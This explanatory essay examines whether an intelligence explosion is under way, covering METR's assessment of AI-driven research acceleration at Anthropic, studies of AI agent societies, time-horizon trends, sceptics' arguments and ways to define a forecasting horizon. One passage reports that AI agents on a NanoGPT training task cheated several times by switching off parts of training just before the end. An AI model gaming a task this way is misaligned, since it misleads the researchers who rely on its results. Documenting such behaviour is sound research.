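Evans and colleagues also draw on research into reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of these models simulate debates between different points of view. Training that rewards only correct answers makes such debates more common, and researchers improved accuracy by encouraging them. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that good reasoning is social even inside one mind. But it also means a single model can hold the debate by itself, which weakens the case that a society of models is needed.

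*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason to expect collective growth. A system that works only on itself can't learn about parts of the world that its data don't cover, so self-improvement brings diminishing returns. A network of people and machines, however, keeps getting new information. This is a good objection to a program that improves in isolation, but a weaker one to an AI company, which runs experiments and collects data as part of the self-improvement loop.

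Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, one of which is recursive improvement. Another is a large group of AGIs that works like a company or a market and could share information much faster than people do. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical models would gain from working together.

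Two studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, found little sign of collective intelligence. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted tasks from accounts that looked like ordinary agents. The tasks included very hard exam questions, problems that required combining information from several contributors, and counting in sequence. More than two million agents had accounts, but the group did worse on the hard questions than a single leading model. Most posts got no reply, even when the task was only to count. When agents did respond, they often combined the information correctly, so the main problem was low participation.

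*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that 93.5% of Moltbook posts received no replies. In many discussions, a few popular agents attracted commenters who didn't interact with each other. On a scale where 1 means everyone in a group participates equally, Moltbook scored 0.41, while face-to-face contacts among 403 people at an event scored 0.69.

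Lu and colleagues conclude that agents are limited by how they are connected rather than by how capable they are. Their experiments with 22 models only partly support this. The pattern of participation was the same for every model, as would be expected when the experimenters fixed the format of the discussion, but the models' behavior within that format varied enormously. Under identical conditions, almost none of the agents running on one model adopted a proposed norm, while almost all of the agents running on another did. This result also concerns adopting norms, which is different from solving problems.

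Moltbook is a weak test of what organized groups could do, because nobody gave its agents a common goal or a reason to answer each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams with assigned tasks in 260 configurations, giving each team the same computing budget as a single agent. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which it could divide into parts. A team of independent agents did 70% worse than one agent on planning tasks where each step depended on the last.

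Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, teamwork will help less as models improve, whereas a loop would require it to help more. The fixed budget may explain some of this, since each added agent left less computing power for the others. A growing organization could add computing power along with agents.

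None of these studies measures a feedback loop. A society's intelligence would explode only if the society used it to become larger or better organized, and each gain helped bring about the next. Evans and colleagues estimate neither the returns nor the length of a cycle. They write that the intelligence explosion is "already here", which stretches the term to cover almost any large rise in collective ability. A mixed society could run Kremer's loop much faster than people did, because agents can copy themselves and divide up a task within minutes, but AI would then be providing most of the speed.

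### Sudden gains without feedback

Steady progress can look like an explosion too. In Sandberg's simple "linear takeover" model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly (Y = a + bt). Suppose that the least able adult scores 95 on some scale and the most able scores 100, and that machines start at 0 and gain 5 points a year. Machines take 19 years to match the least able adult, but only one more year to match the most able.

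People would be surprised because they notice differences near the human level more than differences far below it. Sandberg represents this by letting apparent intelligence grow as e^(a+bt). He adds that a machine's ability to affect the world might follow a similar curve, in which case the jump would be real. The machines' intelligence has no effect on b, so there is no feedback. Sandberg therefore classifies the model under the emergence of superintelligence and phase transitions rather than intelligence explosions.

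The assumption that b is constant is harder to defend once machines surpass the best human researchers, since they could then work on AI themselves. Growth would stay linear only if their work made no difference, or if the research got harder at exactly the rate needed to offset their work.

Human researchers might also produce a large leap before AI contributes much. AISafety.info, an educational site, points out that a sudden rise to superintelligence doesn't require recursive self-improvement. It reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary human work on AI may bring leaps big enough to reach superintelligence before recursive self-improvement does. A new paradigm, such as a completely different kind of network or training method, could produce such a leap. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

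Companies might even reach superintelligence by buying more chips, without any AI having to improve another. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms triple what the same hardware can do. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. If human-level AGI existed by then, companies could run billions of very fast copies of it. They find it hard to deny that such a group would be superintelligent, even if each member stayed at human level.

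None of these jumps is an intelligence explosion under the growth definition, however high it goes. Chan and colleagues would also exclude a leap made by human researchers, because they define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that AI drives. The distinction affects what to expect, though people already faced with a superintelligence would have more urgent concerns. After a single breakthrough, progress may return to its old pace, while a strong loop would soon bring further gains. AI research would also speed up as a loop got going, which could provide some warning, whereas a human breakthrough could come while research was moving at its usual pace. A leap could still start a loop if the resulting AI was good enough at AI research.

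Rapid technological change is not by itself an intelligence explosion. In the 1998 exchange, Bostrom considered a world with advanced nanotechnology, which could build almost anything out of individual molecules, but without superintelligence. He expected very fast progress but no singularity, because people would still find it enormously difficult to design complex machines. Vinge agreed, and thought that the tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. In 1993 he had already predicted that technology without superhuman minds would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Bostrom also expected nanotechnology to lead to superintelligence fairly soon, partly by providing much more powerful computers. Nanotechnology would then help cause an intelligence explosion, but the explosion would begin only when the new minds started to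 speed up their own improvement.

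## What measurements inside AI companies show

Fast progress and heavy use of AI in research don't by themselves show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Progress has to speed up because AI is doing research, not because companies hired more people or bought more chips. Under the growth definition, the pace also has to keep rising. If AI doubled the speed of research once, the next three years would bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the speed doubled every year, they would bring fourteen (2 + 4 + 8).

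*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Companies have published most about the first step, which is the easiest to measure.

### How much of the research AI does

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to Chan and colleagues. This would directly speed up research and development only modestly. If that work used to take 26% of the time and AI now did it instantly, Amdahl's law implies that research and development as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The 26% figure also excludes work that people do with AI's help, and Anthropic told METR that this help was still the main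 way AI sped up its research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its coding agents finish a research task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. In a separate question about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team.

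Counts of code give larger numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. METR (2026) estimated the gain in a researcher's total output, assuming each line was as good as before. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time, the gain under a standard economic model is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The other models METR tried also gave more than 2. The true gain is smaller if the new code is wordier or worse than the old.

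Employees' own estimates are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Respondents put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

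METR's own studies give further reason for caution. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI made work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In an experiment in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools and estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. The repeat had a serious selection problem, and the gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks it missed.

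Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would exceed the gain in overall progress, because experiments also need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is a large Anthropic model from the spring of 2026) estimates that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Redwood Research interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying that they would have to work about eight times as fast.

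### METR's review of Anthropic

A more direct test is whether a company's models improve faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt at this test. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October, with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff members. The data covered test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and the company's own analyses of what was driving progress. This list comes from METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement).

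METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is an index of test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Anthropic has its own version, which includes private tests. When METR plotted Anthropic's models on this index over time, the line became about twice as steep around October 2025.

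The size of the change depends on which models the analysis includes and how it treats them.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
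| Ord's reading, with a one-off jump for Mythos | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the figure for other companies' models, which raises the possibility that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR accepts that possibility, but suggests that Anthropic's models may also have been less tuned to the tests. Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Such a jump raises the later points on the chart without making later progress any faster.

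Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers Ord's point fair but passes on a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris says that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of its analysis that Anthropic let it publish. METR does say that the withheld evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

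METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics doubt it can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even so, METR contradicted Anthropic on whether the company had crossed an important threshold in its safety policy, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below that factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version in which Anthropic added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.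 According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this figure largely by ruling out other explanations. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. The timing also suggested AI was responsible, because the acceleration began around the time Anthropic's model, Claude, became able to write code alone for hours. In interviews, researchers credited AI with large gains in their own areas, and some described early signs of AI making research contributions by itself.

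METR reached its 80% by elimination, so the figure depends on how complete its list of alternatives was, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Mythos was the first model to rise well above the old trend. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, reports that when Anthropic presented the model in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. METR's 80% describes the pace in the autumn of 2026 and doesn't apply to everything Anthropic gained over the year.

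The most important omission from METR's public list may be the compute that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from the compute that trains the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

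labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress goes twice as fast. With the extra labor alone, it would go 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so the labor accounts for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share at Anthropic is also below 50%.

A software explosion requires AI to speed up research while the stock of chips stays fixed. If the company bought more chips to keep up with its AI, one could reasonably say that AI caused the whole increase, but that wouldn't help the case for a software explosion. Davidson thinks a doubling driven by labor refutes the strongest claims that compute holds research back, though he still finds it plausible that compute will become a limit later. If research compute doubled too, the recent speed-up is much weaker evidence of how far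 labor can speed up research without more compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support to both METR and Tadepalli in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. This makes it harder to attribute the year's progress to bigger training runs, although "most" allows for exceptions such as the one Ord has in mind. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and we can't tell from the improvement in algorithms alone whether people or AI found them.

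### Whether the pace is still rising

A straight trend line with one bend fits a single lasting doubling of the pace. It also fits the first year of a pace that will keep rising, because a year of data contains too few models to show a curve. In the second case, according to Rodriguez, two years of progress would take a year at first, then six months, three months and six weeks. METR thinks the speed-up may itself be increasing, and it found no shortage of algorithms, data or compute that would clearly stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

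A similar acceleration occurred in 2024, when AI was not yet doing much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster that April, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October. The change coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, possibly because companies hadn't trained their models for that kind of work. A new training method can therefore nearly double the slope of an index without any feedback from AI to research. METR objects to such explanations because the effect of a single breakthrough should fade, but the 2024 speed-up lasted at least a year and a half.

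Time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, have the longest record. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (about 4.3 months), so horizons are now doubling somewhat faster.

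The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the time a skilled person needs for each task as known, although few people attempted some tasks and nobody finished others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes twice as long as METR believes, all the horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave its longest tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

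The sharpest acceleration on record is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the loss of its successive base models on the company's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown. Measuring loss doesn't require anyone to choose exam questions or grade answers. But the data don't show whether people or AI found the improvements, and OpenAI wrote that an AI-driven avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

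METR's review moved Davidson a long way toward expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He now thinks better models supply much more research labor than he had believed, but he has changed his mind less about how much that labor can achieve without more compute. He adds that part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier for a while, as it did with reinforcement learning.

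### The case for doubt

The technologist Ramez Naam gave four reasons for skepticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post for the economics blog Noahpinion. He argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He also argued that each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, so continued acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money. Finally, he saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

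METR answered the last point two months later. Anthropic's public models alone still fit a one-time jump at Mythos with ordinary progress before and after it, but the scores of its unreleased models, which Naam could not see, make that reading harder to defend. His point still holds in a weaker form, because the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies.

Naam's claim about short tasks has held up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that real research work is far messier than METR's tasks and that AI's time horizon on it is far shorter. OpenAI's figures support him on the length of the time horizon. Its agents succeeded on just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which implies a horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's 27.

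He also says that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. At lower success rates, however, growth looks similar to METR's trend. In October the agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they did in March on tasks half as long (23%). Their October success rate fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If it fell by about the same amount with the next doubling, the agents would match their March success rate on tasks four times as long. METR's trend also gives nearly a fourfold increase over those seven months. AI's ability to complete long tasks some of the time seems to be improving faster than its reliability on short ones, and a company that wants to leave research to AI needs reliability.

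The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas quantify the argument about diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion's summary, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that research spending has risen faster, so each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also fit an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

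Later data haven't overturned this, and Tadepalli's point about research compute is consistent with it, since both imply that part of the recent acceleration came from companies spending more. This doesn't settle whether an explosion is possible, because AI could still add research effort faster than the difficulty rises. The effort needed for a unit of progress also depends on the unit. If each point on an index stands for a fixed percentage gain in some underlying ability, the effort needed per point should rise steadily.

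*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tests research skills that benchmarks rarely cover. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

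METR saw the same weakness when it added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR had earlier tried AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. It measured how much one could spend on an agent before people became the cheaper way to get the same improvement. The Decoder reports that this limit was a few thousand dollars for the best models, compared with about $250,000 worth of human effort in the project so far. Most of the improvements the models found were small adjustments to settings, and several times the models cheated, for example by switching off parts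 of the training just before the end. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are now several releases old, so the result mainly shows how little AI could contribute alone until recently.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks these gaps will close quickly. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that in both fields a computer can check the results, so models can practice thousands of times, and that persistence uncovers many easy gains that people missed. His argument is convincing for work like making a training run faster, but less so for choosing a research direction, because that choice may take months to prove right or wrong. METR's and Epoch AI's results suggest that models are still weakest at choosing directions.

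### What AI researchers expected

Interviews can reach people who know the private data, but they rely on those people's opinions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers found participants through papers on recursive self-improvement, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

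Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research projects, and then runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers knew more about unreleased models, but they had chosen to work on the technology and may have had a financial stake in it, so the split doesn't show which group was right.

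Few of those invited took part, and many were chosen because they had written or thought about the subject, so the numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The definition that Field and colleagues gave the participants was also ambiguous. It describes an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", but with only exponential growth as the result. Participants who expected steady exponential progress and participants who expected ever shorter doubling times could both have accepted it. One company researcher used the other definition and called the singularity "an event horizon", because they couldn't picture what would come after something that improved itself so quickly.

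Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting internal use was that a release would help competitors. Since then, METR has estimated Anthropic's acceleration based partly on three models that the public had never seen. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits on such research, but almost all favored rules to make it more transparent.

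### Causes and scales that remain tangled

During the period METR studied, Anthropic's models took on more of the research, the company probably gave its researchers more compute, and training methods changed. These changes reinforced each other, since a better model makes extra compute more useful and a new training method makes a better model. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the credit into percentages. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure of less than half are also partly answers to different questions. METR asks how much of the speed-up AI is responsible for today, while Tadepalli asks how much would remain without the added chips. The companies own the records that could narrow the range, such as how much research compute each team used and which advances came from AI. Anthropic showed METR many of these records but let it publish few.

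Even with more disclosure, the speed of AI progress would be hard to measure. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that claims about speed need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property. Since early 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times as fast as before, while Anthropic's index has been rising about twice as fast since October 2025. METR's time horizons are doubling only about 20% more often than their average since 2023. These figures come from different models and periods, but different measures could show different speedups even for the same models. The doubled rate on Anthropic's index may exaggerate the change, because the index covers work that is easy to check and that companies train for. It may also understate the change.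 METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't sped up much, although in the same period AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

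## Defining the idea by how far ahead people can forecast

The horizon definition seems to avoid the need for an agreed scale of AI capability. People can usually tell whether a forecast came true without agreeing on how to measure intelligence, so they might detect an intelligence explosion by noticing that their forecasts fail sooner than they used to. But writers have used the idea of a horizon to make at least three different claims, only one of which describes something measurable.

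### Three claims about foresight

The boldest claim is that nobody can know anything about the world beyond a certain date. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay with the "opaque wall", Vinge asks what will happen a month or two after the event and answers that he has only analogies. Yet he also predicts minds that communicate far faster than speech allows and that copy or merge parts of themselves. He says that people are free to set the initial conditions and so make the outcome less hostile, which makes sense only if they can foresee some effects of what they do. Bostrom argued in the 1998 exchange that if the consequences were completely unknowable, nobody would have a reason to try to bring the event about in a desirable way.

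The physicist Michael Nielsen, another commentator in that exchange, pointed out that prediction doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could justifiably give a Clinton win a very high probability. A future is wholly unpredictable only if we have no reason to think any outcome more likely than any other. Hardly any future is that unpredictable, because the laws of physics alone rule out many outcomes.

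Vinge's fallback was that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He called this the mild form of his claim and thought it very credible, though his intuition still favored the strong form. The mild form is about understanding, which is different from forecasting. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing what caused them, and modern meteorologists understand storms quite well but can't say where one will be in two months. People might understand less about a world with superhuman minds and still predict parts of it, so the mild form sets no limit on how far ahead they can forecast.

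The remaining claim is that the forecasting horizon keeps shrinking. Vinge made a rough observation of this kind in 1993. When he began writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed "more like eighteen months". He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age, though he saw the same effect in others. His figure measures how soon an idea becomes commonplace rather than how long a forecast stays accurate. Still, it is a length of time that can shrink gradually, so it is much easier to turn into a definition than a wall is.

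### Horizons that move

In one of the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Michael Lorrey described the singularity as "the horizon of any man's vision of the future". As technology accelerates, he wrote, the horizon seems to come closer, but the people approaching it also become more intelligent and so see further. He concluded that nobody will ever reach the singularity because it is always in the future. He also thought that the society growing up around the Internet was already beyond the horizon for some people alive in 1998.

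Lorrey often comes closer to denying that the horizon shrinks than to asserting it. In his account, better foresight counteracts the faster pace of change, and if the two cancel exactly, the horizon stays at the same distance and no event occurs. The horizon shrinks only if the pace of change grows faster than people's ability to foresee it. Den Otter, who answered Lorrey the same day, preferred to identify the singularity with the emergence of superintelligence, which would be a real event at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away, for every observer.

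Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, wanted to replace "Singularity" with "Concept Horizon". He liked that the new term implies an observer, that people can cross the horizon at many different points, and that its position is always elusive. Every prediction, he wrote, has an observer who estimates chosen quantities a certain time ahead. He thought most people had already lost sight of where civilization was going, but large research organizations might come to predict the whole system better than anyone before them. If so, horizons could shorten for the public while they lengthen for those organizations.

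Kevin Kelly treated the moving horizon as a reason to drop the idea. In his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he pointed out that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart seems to shoot upward just before the present, whenever the present is. A chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. He called the singularity a mirage that travels with us, and he stood by this when he reposted the essay twenty years later.

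This is right about exponential growth, which looks the same from every point on the curve. It doesn't apply to the growth equation with an exponent above 1, whose curve becomes infinite on the same date for every observer. A forecasting horizon also doesn't depend on how steep a chart looks. If forecasts made in every decade since 1800 had held up for ten years, and new ones then began to fail after only one year, a record of the forecasts would show the change.

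Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, objected that his metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole and had nothing to do with infinity. He said seeing past such a horizon was difficult but not impossible. Unlike Lorrey's horizon, which retreats as the ship advances, a black hole's stays where it is while someone falls toward it.

Vinge accepted that a person who became more than human would see the event as a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity" for two reasons. "Horizon" suggested past technological changes, which flexible human minds had absorbed, whereas he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. "Horizon" also implies that the person who crosses it remains the same individual. Vinge doubted this and compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. Describing that as merely enhancing the embryo seems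 to miss most of what happened. He granted that "horizon" has one advantage because it implies change will continue.

His two reasons concern how different the new minds will be and whether they will still be us, not forecasting. So Vinge, whose image of a wall inspired the horizon definition, defended his word by appealing to superhuman minds.

### What a definition has to specify

A statement such as "the future is becoming harder to predict" has no definite meaning until someone fills in four things.

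- *The forecaster.* This could be a particular person, a panel, a prediction market or an AI system, with access to stated information.
- *The question.* Forecasts of next year's best AI model, of unemployment and of election results can fail at very different lead times.
- *The baseline.* This is a simple rule that the forecasts have to beat, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue".
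- *The margin.* Forecasts have to beat the baseline by some minimum amount, or a trivial advantage at a lead time of fifty years would count.

Let h be the lead time of a forecast. The forecaster's skill at that lead time is

skill(h) = 1 − (forecaster's average error at h) / (baseline's average error at h)

The forecasting horizon is the longest h at which the skill is at least as large as the margin. A rapid and continuing fall in this horizon could be called a horizon explosion.

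The following scores are invented for illustration. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, and the error is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability of yes and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The baseline forecasts 50% on every question, so its error is always 0.25.

| Lead time | Forecaster's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | 60% |
| 2 years | 0.18 | 28% |
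| 3 years | 0.22 | 12% |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 4% |

The longest of these lead times that passes is three years with a margin of 10% and two years with a margin of 25%. Either margin is defensible, but anyone who wants to show that the horizon is shrinking has to use the same margin throughout.

The choice of baseline can distort the measured horizon more. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 20% in a quiet year, and forecasters are typically off by a factor of 1.3. A baseline that predicts no change is off by a factor of only 1.2, so it beats the forecasters. In a later year the measure grows tenfold and forecasters are off by a factor of three. They now beat the baseline, which is off by a factor of ten. By this test, the horizon has lengthened from less than a year to at least a year, although the forecasts have become much worse. A baseline that extends the recent trend would often avoid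 this problem, and so would a fixed limit on the size of the error.

### How the pace of change affects the horizon

Faster change shortens the forecasting horizon if forecasts fail after a certain amount of change rather than after a certain number of years. For example, suppose forecasts hold until the world has gone through ten years' worth of change at today's pace. The horizon is then ten years if the pace stays the same, and one year if change is steadily ten times faster.

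If the pace is also rising, the ten years' worth is used up sooner. Let S be the amount of change that forecasts can survive, v the present pace and g the continuous rate at which the pace grows. The change over the next h years adds up to (v/g) × (e^(gh) − 1). Setting this equal to S gives

h = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × S/v)

The table uses S = 10, and its last column also uses g = 0.5. That is a continuous growth rate of 50% a year, which multiplies the pace by about 1.65 each year.

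| Present pace | Horizon if the pace stays steady | Horizon if the pace grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| Twice today's | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times today's | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| 100 times today's | 37 days | 36 days |

Acceleration matters most while the pace is slow, because forecasters are then looking far enough ahead for the growth to build up. At a hundred times today's pace, acceleration makes almost no difference.

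One measurement of the horizon therefore can't distinguish a single speed-up from a runaway. The horizon would be one year at a steady ten times today's pace, but also at 7.7 times today's pace if the pace were growing by 50% a year. Two years later, it would still be one year in the steady case but only about five months in the accelerating case.

The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a speed-up close to the one in the table. Their paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), concludes that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. In their model, which resembles Jones's, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year in the decade after it matches the human total. They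 acknowledge that physical experiments and equipment would slow some fields, but think the surplus research effort is large enough to make up for the delay.

How far ahead people could forecast during a decade containing a century of change would depend on how the pace varied. If the pace were ten times today's throughout, the horizon in the illustration would stay at one year. If the pace instead started at today's level and rose at a constant rate of about 36% a year, the decade would still contain a century of change, but the horizon would be 4.2 years at the start and about three months at the end, when the pace would be 37 times today's.

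MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

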